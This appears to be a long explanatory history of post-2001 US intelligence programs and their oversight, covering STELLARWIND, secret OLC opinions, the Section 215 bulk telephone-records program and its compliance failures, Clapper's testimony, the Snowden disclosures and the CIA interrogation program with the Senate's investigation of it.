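OLC normally has several lawyers review an opinion and asks the agencies concerned for comments. The White House controlled who could know about STELLARWIND, and Yoo was the only OLC lawyer allowed to know until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of Yoo's work on it from the press. Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson was never told about the program, although Ashcroft asked the White House to include him.

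The NSA's lawyers could not read the opinions either. Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, asked Addington for a copy soon after the program began. Addington refused but read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure telephone. Deitz still advised Hayden that the program was legal. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002, and when he later asked for the opinions for an audit, Addington angrily turned him down. Goldsmith found this "shocking" and thought the NSA might have caught Yoo's mistakes early if it had seen the opinions. Another senior NSA lawyer saw no need to read them because he cared mainly about whether the Justice Department was comfortable with the program.

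The FISA court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the program in January 2002. Ashcroft made clear that he was not asking the court to approve it. When Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, asked about the president's authority, she was allowed to read a letter from Yoo at the White House but not to keep it. She had no case in which to rule on the program itself, but she told the Justice Department to remove information obtained through it from applications for court orders. James Baker, who was in charge of those applications, had to ask his staff to change them without telling them why. Kollar-Kotelly asked the White House to let other judges know about the program, but it did not do so until January 2006.

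Hayden first briefed four members of Congress on STELLARWIND: the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Officials held 17 congressional briefings before the public learned of the program in December 2005. Hayden told the Offices of Inspectors General that nobody in Congress had ever suggested stopping it. The law lets presidents restrict briefings in this way for covert action, but STELLARWIND was intelligence collection. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that limiting the briefings to so few members appeared inconsistent with the law.

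Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) reproduces his explanation that he felt unable to fully evaluate the activities, "much less endorse" them, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. He added that they sounded like a data-mining project whose funding the Senate was trying to cut. The reporter James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

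Rockefeller released the letter after the program became public. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the committee, replied that senators had "significant tools" and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools," according to The Washington Times (2005). Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself. Rockefeller did acquiesce, taking the matter no further for more than two years. He could have tried to block the program's funding, but he would have had to persuade colleagues without telling them what the money was for.

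### March 2004

In December 2003 Goldsmith and Philbin warned Gonzales and Addington that the program might not survive legally in its current form. Goldsmith did not get permission to tell James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, until the new year. Comey shared his concerns.

On March 4, 2004, Ashcroft agreed with Comey that the program had legal problems. A few hours later Ashcroft was hospitalized with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general. Bush's authorization of the program was due to expire on March 11. On March 6 Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that some of the NSA's activities should stop, but the White House disagreed. On March 9 Cheney suggested to other officials that Bush might have to renew the program without the Justice Department. He also warned Comey that refusing to approve the renewal could lead to thousands of deaths.

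The next afternoon Cheney and others briefed the Gang of Eight, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the members had agreed that the program should continue, but Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle denied it. Bush then sent Gonzales and his chief of staff, Andrew Card, to Ashcroft's hospital room with the new authorization. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft told the visitors his legal objections, said he was not the attorney general at the moment, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

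Bush renewed the program on March 11 anyway, with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. The new order stated explicitly that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and FBI director Robert Mueller wrote one by hand at 1:30 the next morning. That day Comey and Mueller each spoke privately with Bush. It seemed to Comey that Bush had not known the full extent of the department's concerns. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey on a solution. In the meantime Comey let the FBI keep taking part, because Goldsmith advised that Bush's view of the law bound the whole executive branch.

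On March 16 Gonzales rejected Comey's written advice to end some of the activities. Bush changed his mind the next day and modified the program on March 19 and April 2. Censors removed most of the details from the inspectors general's account, but documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk.

The interruption lasted less than four months. In July Kollar-Kotelly approved the same kind of collection under a part of FISA meant for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. Officials told the inspectors general that they had regained all the authority they wanted. In 2006 the FISA court also approved bulk collection of telephone records. The officials who threatened to resign had forced Bush to take the law more seriously, but their dispute was more about the legal basis for the collection than about how much the NSA should collect. Neither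 the public nor most of Congress knew about it.

### The New York Times and the telephone companies

The New York Times knew about the warrantless wiretapping by late 2004 but held the story for about a year at the White House's request. Officials argued that publication would help terrorists. Bill Keller, the paper's executive editor, said they had also assured the paper that the program's legal checks satisfied everyone involved. But several of the government's top lawyers had been ready to resign over the program in March 2004. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau's article appeared on December 16, 2005, shortly before Risen was due to publish the story in a book.

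The next day Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting international communications, but he did not mention the metadata. Gonzales, who had become attorney general, later testified that the 2004 dispute was about other intelligence activities. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Gonzales had not meant to deceive Congress, but that his testimony was misleading because Bush had authorized all the activities in a single order.

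Customers sued AT&T and other companies for helping the NSA. In July 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vaughn Walker, refused to dismiss the main case against AT&T on state secrets grounds. Congress ended these suits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The act required judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorized the surveillance and officials had found it lawful. Supporters of this immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrorist attack and might refuse to help in future if they were punished. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

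Gonzales told the inspectors general that the attorney general's signature was meant partly to reassure the companies. In 2007 the Senate intelligence committee reported that every letter to them but one had cited the attorney general's view that the program was legal, and the exception had cited the White House counsel's. An opinion that even the NSA's lawyers could not read helped protect the companies from legal claims by their customers. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK had asked for similar protection in 1947, but the defense secretary could promise it only for the current administration.

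The immunity did not cover the government, but suing it proved almost as hard. In 2010 Walker ruled that officials had illegally wiretapped an Islamic charity and its lawyers. An appeals court overturned the resulting award in 2012 because Congress had not allowed such claims against the government. The 2008 law also gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the wiretapping he acknowledged in 2005.

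### How useful it was

Hayden considered the program a success. He told senators in 2006 that if it had existed before September 2001, the NSA would almost certainly have identified two of the hijackers. To measure the results, the FBI counted a lead as significant if it helped identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. In a sample of the NSA's leads from 2001 to 2005, 1.2 percent met this standard. In a second study, which covered leads from August 2004 to January 2006, none did.

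Mueller said he "would not dismiss the potency of a program based on the percentage of hits," and one important lead might outweigh many useless ones. But officials at different agencies tended to cite the same few successes, and the CIA had never tracked how it used the information. Secrecy also reduced the program's value, because the CIA at first gave access to many senior managers but few of the analysts who could have followed up the leads. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The ACLU said the program had produced little or no useful information.

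### Secret law

Yoo's and Goldsmith's opinions are examples of *secret law*, legal interpretations that govern what the state may do but that the public cannot read. For years the Justice Department released only eight partial sentences of Yoo's 21-page opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Will Not Declassify 2001 Opinion on Surveillance* reports that the department withheld the rest on the grounds that it was classified and that the government could keep its internal deliberations private.

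Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a legal opinion may reveal how an agency collects intelligence, which would help its targets avoid detection. Officials may also be more willing to ask for advice, and lawyers more willing to tell them no, if their exchanges stay private.

Neither reason for secrecy fits Yoo's opinion very well. Al-Qaeda would have learned little about the NSA's methods from his argument that FISA could not restrict the president. In January 2006 the Justice Department published much of Goldsmith's reasoning in a white paper, showing that the department could explain the law without revealing technical details. Secrecy also did not produce candid advice in 2001, because it kept out almost everyone who might have disagreed with Yoo.

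In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), law professor Dakota Rudesill found secret law in all three branches of government, including Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinions, FISA court rulings, and the classified documents that accompany some of Congress's bills. Rudesill accepts that some secret law may be necessary, but wants public law to prevail in any conflict and the public to know when secret law exists. *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), by Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, argues for stricter limits, including a deadline for publication. It reports that at least 74 OLC documents on national security from 2002 to 2009 were still classified. Goitein's main objection is that people cannot hold a government to account for laws they cannot see. Congress also cannot correct an interpretation it does not know about.

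Secret opinions can also outlast the emergency that produced them. In early 2014 Caroline Krass, a former acting head of OLC, acknowledged to Senator Ron Wyden that Goldsmith's opinion was still in force. She suggested that the government was not relying on it, according to emptywheel's *Executive Still Hiding Its Phone Dragnet Self-Authorization* (2014).

OLC wrote another secret opinion in 2025, this time on military strikes. In September the armed forces began killing people on boats that the government said were carrying drugs from Latin America. CNN reported in October that the classified opinion justified strikes on a secret list of cartels. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained that the administration had briefed Republicans on the strikes without inviting Democrats. In November, after the military had killed dozens of people, the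 administration let more members of Congress read the opinion in a secure room. They had better access than Rockefeller had in 2003, but like him they were reviewing something the government was already doing.

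## Bulk telephone records, the secret court ruling and the Snowden disclosures

From May 2006 to November 2015, the FISA court ordered American telephone companies to send the NSA their customers' call records every day, including records of local calls. The NSA had been collecting such records since 2001 on President Bush's orders alone. The court based its orders on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials kept this reading of the law secret until June 2013, when the Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The fullest public study of the program is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

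### How every call became "relevant"

Congress first let the FBI obtain business records through the FISA court in 1998. The FBI could seek records only from transport and telephone companies, hotels, storage firms and car rental firms, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 removed both limits in October 2001. The FBI could then demand "any tangible things" from anyone, as long as it wanted them for an authorized investigation. In March 2006, after months of argument over how far this power went, Congress required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation.

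Two months later the Justice Department used the new wording to justify collecting almost all telephone records. The telephone companies had become nervous after the New York Times exposed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. USA Today was also investigating the call records and published its findings on May 11, 2006, though the government did not confirm them. With a court order, the companies would no longer have to rely on the president's authority.

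The government's lawyers admitted that many of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. But they argued that the whole collection was relevant, because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a large archive, and nobody could tell in advance which records would matter. They relied heavily on Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's 2004 decision to allow bulk collection of internet metadata. That program was narrower, because the NSA took data only from channels relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages.

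According to PCLOB, the lawyers' memorandum left out several problems. Under Section 215 the FBI receives the records, but these records would go to the NSA. The government wanted new records every day, though the law appeared to cover only records that a company already had. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids telephone companies to give the government customer records except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The government did not raise that conflict with the court until late 2008.

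Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on May 24, 2006, one day after the date on the memorandum. His ten-page order set rules for handling the records but did not explain why the law allowed the NSA to have them. The court renewed the program about every 90 days, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining how Section 215 authorized bulk collection until August 2013, after the leak.

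Judges let investigators demand large sets of documents to find a few useful ones, but such demands normally concern a particular person, company or period. The government's argument had no comparable limit, because almost any large collection of information might later help someone search for an unknown suspect.

### What three steps can reach

The NSA received the same telephone metadata as it had under Bush's orders. The records did not include names, but most numbers are easy to match to names. Some calls, such as one to a suicide hotline at two in the morning, need little interpretation. Five years of records could show that someone was seeing a cancer specialist, attending a mosque or talking to a reporter.

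Before searching the database for a number, analysts needed one of 22 NSA officials to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist group. They could then follow its contacts for three steps. If everyone has 100 contacts and none of them overlap, the first step reaches 100 people, the second reaches 10,000, and the third reaches a million. People at the third step have never called the suspect or anyone the suspect has called.

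Real contacts overlap, which lowers the total, but a busy number such as a taxi company's can connect thousands of strangers, though the NSA removed some such numbers. PCLOB used a more cautious figure of 75 contacts each, which gives 5,625 numbers at the second step and more than 420,000 at the third. The NSA searched for nearly 300 starting numbers in 2012. The board calculated that, at that rate, a year's results could involve 120 million telephone numbers, although this ignores overlap between different suspects' contacts.

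In late 2012 the court allowed the NSA to run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store." Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without suspecting the person they were looking for. They could keep the records beyond the usual five years, and the court did not require the NSA to log their searches. The suspicion rule therefore gave little protection to anyone whose records had already turned up in a search for someone else.

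### The violations of 2006 to 2009

The suspicion rule was the court's main safeguard, and the NSA had been breaking it every day since the first order. Justice Department lawyers learned this at an NSA briefing on the program in January 2009. The NSA automatically compared incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list that month, only 1,935 had met the suspicion standard. Yet the NSA had been telling the court since August 2006 that it checked foreign numbers against the standard before adding them.

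NSA officials explained that some of them had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, not records that were still arriving. In an order of March 2, 2009, Judge Reggie Walton of the FISA court wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity" (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). It would have let the NSA avoid the rule whenever it liked, because the agency itself decided when to archive a record. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft of the first false report and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true," but nobody corrected it. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had understood the whole technical system.

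Analysts had also broken the rule in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing which database they were in. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but two analysts used 280 more unapproved numbers that winter. The agency also discovered a second automated tool that had been searching the records improperly since 2006. Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively."

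Walton let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly sworn that it was vital to national security, but he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except when lives were in immediate danger. He also doubted the evidence of the program's value. After nearly three years, the government had pointed to only three preliminary FBI investigations.

In June 2009 the government reported another violation. The NSA had put search results that included information about Americans into a database that other agencies could open. That September, Walton let the NSA resume approving its own searches, under more detailed rules. The NSA told the court about more mishandled data the same month, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the case.

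PCLOB found no evidence of bad faith, and without deceit the violations do not quite count as an escape from oversight. But they affected the court in much the same way, because its judges renewed the program for more than two years based on a false description.

On October 3, 2011, Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court complained that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection program for the third time in less than three years. The first was about the alert list. The second was about the bulk collection of internet metadata, where virtually every record included some data the court had not authorized. The third was about internet messages that the NSA collected under a different law, Section 702 of FISA. Bates found part of that collection illegal and unconstitutional but approved most of what the government wanted,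 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### What Congress could read

The law required the attorney general to send the court's significant rulings to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses. Those four committees received the 2006 order and the government's application, and officials briefed them on the program. Committee rules barred all other members of Congress from reading either document.

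Before Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, officials prepared a five-page paper for the rest of the members. Members could read it only in a secure room, could not take their notes away, and could not discuss it with their personal staff, who were not eligible for the necessary clearance. The officials wrote that the NSA was collecting records of "substantially all" the calls that certain companies handled. They did not explain how the law allowed this, and they did not mention that analysts could follow contacts for three steps. They acknowledged "technical compliance problems" but left out Walton's conclusion that the safeguards had never worked.

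In 2011 the Senate intelligence committee offered the paper to every senator, but the House intelligence committee did not offer it to every representative. Representatives first elected in November 2010 had therefore never been offered either version when they voted to extend Section 215 until 2015. They could still attend briefings by executive branch officials, but they needed to know what to ask about.

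On May 26, 2011, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a member of the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that when Americans discovered how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." Secrecy rules barred him from saying what the interpretation was. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall proposed an amendment that criticized secret interpretations of the law, but they withdrew it after the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, promised hearings. Wyden could have described the program on the Senate floor without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say there. But the Senate could have punished him, and he would probably have lost his committee seat.

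### Clapper's answer

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the DNI, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper's reply, "No, sir," was untrue, as was the "Not wittingly" he added when Wyden pressed him.

Wyden's office had sent Clapper's staff the question a day earlier, and asked afterward whether he wanted to correct his answer. Clapper's general counsel, Robert Litt, later wrote that Clapper was surprised to learn of the mistake, but that his office could not correct it publicly because the program was classified. After the leak, Clapper told NBC News that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could. In a letter to Feinstein later that June, he apologized and said he had been thinking of a different program. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first suggests he chose his answer deliberately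 and the second that he misunderstood the question. The Justice Department never charged him.

Clapper misled the public and the members of Congress who had not been briefed, but not the committee, whose members had known about the program for years. Other senators on the committee could also have asked him to correct the record, but none did so in public. Their silence is a clearer case of acquiescence than Wyden's, because he had at least asked the question.

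### Why customers could not sue

Two weeks before the hearing, the Supreme Court had decided *Clapper v. Amnesty International* by five votes to four. The lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who challenged Section 702 in the case often spoke to people abroad whom the NSA might well want to monitor, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending" before someone can sue. He said the plaintiffs' fears depended on a chain of guesses that the government would target their contacts, choose this law over another, get the FISA court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. Money spent on avoiding surveillance did not count either, because otherwise people could create a right to sue by being cautious. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented,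 writing that the interception was very likely and that courts often accept a reasonable probability of harm.

The majority denied that its ruling would put the surveillance beyond review, because the government would have to notify criminal defendants before using the evidence against them, and they could challenge it. The government's lawyer had assured the justices that defendants would be notified, but prosecutors had not been notifying those whose cases drew on Section 702. The Justice Department began notifying them in October 2013, after its lawyers discovered the problem.

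Telephone customers had even less chance of a hearing. Section 215 orders barred the companies from telling anyone about the orders. After USA Today's 2006 article, the writer Studs Terkel and others sued AT&T over the records, but a federal judge in Chicago dismissed the case because the state secrets privilege kept the plaintiffs from proving that AT&T had handed over any records.

### The Snowden disclosures

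The order the Guardian published on June 5, 2013, required a Verizon company to give the NSA its call records "on an ongoing daily basis," including records of calls within the United States. The government confirmed the program and, in the following months, published court rulings and its own legal arguments. PCLOB noted that almost all of these official disclosures concerned programs that had already leaked.

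Snowden later said that Clapper's testimony had been his breaking point. But he had contacted a journalist in December 2012, before Clapper testified, so the testimony cannot have been his only reason. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that he had done great damage to national security. The United States charged him with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

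Critics also argued that Snowden should have complained through official channels. For the telephone records, that would probably have achieved little, because the FISA court had approved the program and the intelligence committees already knew about it. He might also have complained to PCLOB, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only days before the Guardian's article.

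### What the records achieved

After the leak, officials cited 54 terrorism cases in which NSA surveillance had helped, but only 12 of them involved Section 215. PCLOB studied the classified evidence on all 12 and found none in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

In the best-known case, Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA discovered him by intercepting emails he sent to an al-Qaeda courier, not through call records. The records identified a phone number belonging to one of his associates, but the FBI already knew about that associate.

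The program was more useful in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident who sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his number and a number in Somalia. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and a jury convicted Moalin and three others in 2013. This was the only case in seven years in which the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. PCLOB thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations.

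In five of the 12 cases, the records suggested that a foreign plot had no American connection, which let investigators concentrate on other leads. Officials called this "peace of mind." The privacy group EPIC objected in *New Reports Reveal Flaw in Government's Justification for NSA Metadata Program* (2014) that the database held less than 30 percent of the country's calls, so a search that found nothing proved little. The missing calls also weaken the government's legal argument, which depended on analysts needing a large and comprehensive archive.

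Officials often argued, as Michael Hayden had in 2006, that the program could have exposed some of the September 11 hijackers. One of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. PCLOB replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and that the government could have asked American companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and failed to tell the FBI.

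The program also gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bombing in Times Square the next year. That record weakens the comparison some officials made to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The comparison is still partly fair, since attacks are rare and seven years is a short time.

### Whether all three branches had approved

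PCLOB's members voted three to two that the program was illegal and should end. Rachel Brand, one of the dissenters, said the meaning of Section 215 was a difficult question, but the government's reading was at least reasonable. Officials in two administrations had adopted that reading in good faith, and more than a dozen FISA court judges had accepted it. Congress had also extended the law twice during the program. Brand added that people saw only a tiny fraction of the records and that the NSA worked under strict rules.

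The argument that Congress approved the program rests on a legal presumption. When Congress reenacts a law, courts often assume that it knows and accepts how judges have interpreted the wording. The PCLOB majority replied that in 2010 and 2011 there was no judicial opinion for Congress to know about, and that most members of Congress could not read even the orders. It added that Congress had only postponed the law's expiration date, and that Congress could not approve something the wording did not allow.

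Defenders can answer that Congress created the intelligence committees so that a few members could judge secret programs for everyone else. This is a good reason to keep an operation's targets and methods within the committees, but a weaker reason to hide what a law means, because the government can publish its interpretation without naming anyone it is watching, as it did for Section 215 in August 2013.

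The judges' approval also carries less weight than their number suggests. They heard only from the government, and until 2009 they had a false account of how the NSA used the records. Judges who later heard both sides in open court disagreed with each other. In December 2013 Judge Richard Leon in Washington found the program probably unconstitutional, and 11 days later Judge William Pauley in New York upheld it.

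A Supreme Court precedent supported Pauley. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they reveal those numbers to the telephone company. Even the majority of PCLOB agreed that officials could rely on this rule. But *Smith* concerned one robbery suspect's telephone, and the police had recorded the numbers for only a few days.

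The executive branch approved the bulk telephone records program under both Bush and Obama. After 2006 the NSA did not hide the program's existence from the White House, the court or the committees, so it lasted more because these overseers acquiesced than because the NSA escaped oversight. Most other members of Congress and the public had no real opportunity to approve or object.

### The end of the program

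In January 2014 President Obama limited searches to two steps from a starting number and asked the court to approve each starting number in advance. He left it to Congress to end the collection.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued within days of the leak. It was a Verizon customer, so the published order gave it the evidence of harm that the plaintiffs in *Amnesty* had lacked. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York overturned Pauley's decision. The judges rejected the idea that records could be relevant because the NSA might use them "at some unknown time in the future" (quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*). In a passage quoted by the ACLU, they warned that the same logic would allow the government to collect everyone's financial, medical and email metadata.

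The court did not decide whether the program was constitutional or order it to stop, since Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, according to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*. Congress was already debating what to do. It could let the law lapse, renew it unchanged or amend it to prevent bulk collection, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* explains.

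Congress chose to amend Section 215, which lapsed for a day before Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. The act banned bulk collection under that section, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk on November 29. From then on the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a phone number the court had approved. Even so, orders for 40 targets produced more than 534 million records in 2017, including duplicates, according to the DNI's office.

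In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records obtained under the new system because some companies had sent data it was not allowed to have. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the NSA then halted the program after weighing the intelligence against the costs and compliance problems. According to the board, the new program had led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information. Congress let Section 215 expire in March 2020, except for investigations already under way.

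That September, a federal appeals court in California ruled in Moalin's appeal that the bulk collection had violated FISA and might also have been unconstitutional. But the judges upheld the convictions because the call records had not tainted the evidence at trial. Officials had presented the case to Congress as proof of what the program could do. After reading the classified file, the judges wrote that any such impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record."

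## The CIA interrogation program and the Senate's investigation of it

The judges in Moalin's appeal could check what officials had told Congress because they had the classified file. For years, the Senate intelligence committee had no comparable records on the CIA's secret prisons. The agency held at least 119 people in them between 2002 and 2008, and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39. After reading the CIA's own records, the committee concluded that the agency had given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information for years. It published its findings and a long summary in December 2014 as the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*.

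### What the CIA did

On September 17, 2001, President Bush authorized the CIA to secretly capture and detain people who posed a serious terrorist threat. His order did not mention interrogation. In March 2002, Pakistani authorities working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the agency mistook for a senior al-Qaeda lieutenant. On August 1, 2002, OLC issued another secret opinion, which approved ten interrogation techniques for use on him.

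Interrogators slammed detainees against walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours, and subjected Abu Zubaydah and others to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. In November 2002 a detainee died, probably of hypothermia, after guards left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor. Two contract psychologists had designed the techniques, though neither had ever conducted an interrogation. The CIA paid their company $81 million and agreed in 2007 to protect it from legal liability. By 2008 contractors held 85 percent of the positions in the unit that ran the program.

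### Who heard about it, and when

On April 18, 2002, the CIA told the Senate committee that it had "no current plans to develop a detention facility," although it was already holding Abu Zubaydah in one. It briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee on the interrogation techniques on September 4, and the Senate committee's leaders, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on September 27. By then interrogators had been using the techniques for nearly two months. Republicans on the Senate committee later replied, in a passage quoted by Emptywheel, that Congress had been in recess in August. The recess explains part of the delay, but not why the CIA briefed the senators three weeks after their House counterparts.

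Graham soon asked for committee staff to visit the prisons and interview interrogators. CIA officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap" and put off the next briefing until he had left the committee. In early 2005 Jay Rockefeller, by then vice chairman, proposed a full investigation. A CIA official wrote that the agency had planned a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up." The day before the committee was due to vote, a senior counterterrorism officer told a colleague that the CIA had to "get out and sell" the program in the press, or Congress might cut the agency's powers and budget.

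Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, did not want an investigation either. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he asked the CIA's inspector general to brief members on the day of the vote, and told him he wanted the minority to leave "knowing this is in good hands." The committee did not approve Rockefeller's proposal. Roberts and his allies acquiesced, although most of them had heard too little about the program to know what they were declining to investigate.

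The CIA was willing to share secrets when that helped the program. In October and November 2005, on instructions from Vice President Cheney's office, it briefed several Republican senators who were not on the committee to influence a bill on the treatment of detainees. The full committee got its first briefing on the techniques on September 6, 2006, hours before Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. At the briefing, CIA director Michael Hayden, who had previously run the NSA, listed the techniques without describing them, would not say where the prisons were, and let only two of the committee's staff attend.

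Six months later Hayden told European ambassadors that every member of both intelligence committees was "fully briefed," and that "this is America's program." The CIA also told the Justice Department that none of the members it briefed had objected, and OLC cited that assurance in a July 2007 opinion as evidence that Congress supported the program. But Senator John McCain had told the CIA in September 2006 that he considered sleep deprivation and waterboarding torture, and Senator Dianne Feinstein had written to Hayden that she could not understand why the program was needed. Lawfare summarizes the CIA's general reply as being that it never gave the department information it knew to be wrong. That is hard to accept here, because the officer who briefed McCain reported the senator's objections in an email the same day.

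### The destroyed videotapes

In 2002 the CIA had videotaped its interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The CIA was evasive about the tapes even with the White House. In June 2003 David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, told the CIA's general counsel he had heard that they existed. The general counsel replied that "tapes were not being made," which left open whether the CIA had made any before.

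In the fall of 2005 Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, warned colleagues that such a commission would expose the tapes. Another official answered that commissions tend to demand a wide range of documents, and that the CIA should have destroyed the tapes years earlier. The Senate rejected Levin's proposal on November 8, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day.

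The New York Times revealed the tapes' destruction on December 6, 2007. Hayden told CIA employees that Congress had known since 2003 about the tapes and the plan to destroy them. According to Truthdig's *Congress Summons CIA Director*, House committee chairman Silvestre Reyes said his members had learned of the destruction only in March 2007, and then indirectly. Hayden also assured the Senate committee that it had lost nothing important, because the interrogators' written cables were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes." He let a few committee staff read the cables.

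The staff reported on the cables in February 2009, and members of both parties wanted to know more. On March 5 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the entire program, and the investigation covered all 119 detainees. CIA officials had helped start it by destroying tapes of two detainees' interrogations, which they had worried an outside commission would discover.

### Six million pages and no interviews

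The CIA would not send its records to the Senate and insisted that committee staff work in a building it leased in Virginia, on a network it had set up for the purpose, called RDINet. Agency staff reviewed documents there, picked out the ones they thought relevant, and moved them to a drive for the Senate, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General (2014). Between early 2009 and late 2012, a small group of Senate staff went through more than six million pages of cables, emails, memos and interview transcripts.

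The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigators did not interview any CIA officials. In August 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder widened a criminal inquiry into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes to cover the treatment of detainees, and the CIA refused to make employees talk to the committee while they might face charges. The committee's Republicans then stopped taking part. Holder closed the inquiry on August 30, 2012, without charging anyone, and the committee adopted its study that December by a vote of 9 to 6.

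Six Republican senators published a dissent. *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) argued that the committee should have questioned witnesses once the criminal inquiry had closed. *Additional Minority Views* (Coburn, Chambliss and colleagues, 2014) noted that the committee had interviewed more than 200 intelligence officers for its 2004 report on Iraq's weapons, which it adopted unanimously. Feinstein, who chaired the committee from 2009, answered that her staff had used the inspector general's interviews with many of the officials involved. Those interviews were not designed to find out what officials told Congress or why, so the Republicans' criticism is fair on the question of intent. It matters less on the question of whether a statement was true, because the staff could often check that against a cable or a transcript.

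### Three statements and the CIA's replies

For example, CIA witnesses testified at a Senate hearing in November 2006 that the agency did not videotape interrogations. After the Times article, the CIA claimed that it had told the committee about the tapes' destruction at that hearing. The transcript contains no such disclosure. In its June 2013 response to the study, the CIA conceded only that Hayden "did not volunteer" the history of the taping, which does not explain why the agency claimed to have told the committee about the destruction.

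Another statement concerned Jose Padilla, an American whom officials suspected of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb" attack. In March 2005 the CIA sent the Justice Department examples of intelligence it credited to its techniques, including what Abu Zubaydah had revealed about Padilla. OLC relied on such examples when it found the techniques legal. But Abu Zubaydah had told FBI agents about Padilla before the CIA used the techniques on him. In 2008 CIA staff drafted an answer to the committee admitting that a lawyer had "simply inadvertently reported this wrong." The agency never sent the draft, and in its formal response five years later it maintained that it had described the case correctly.

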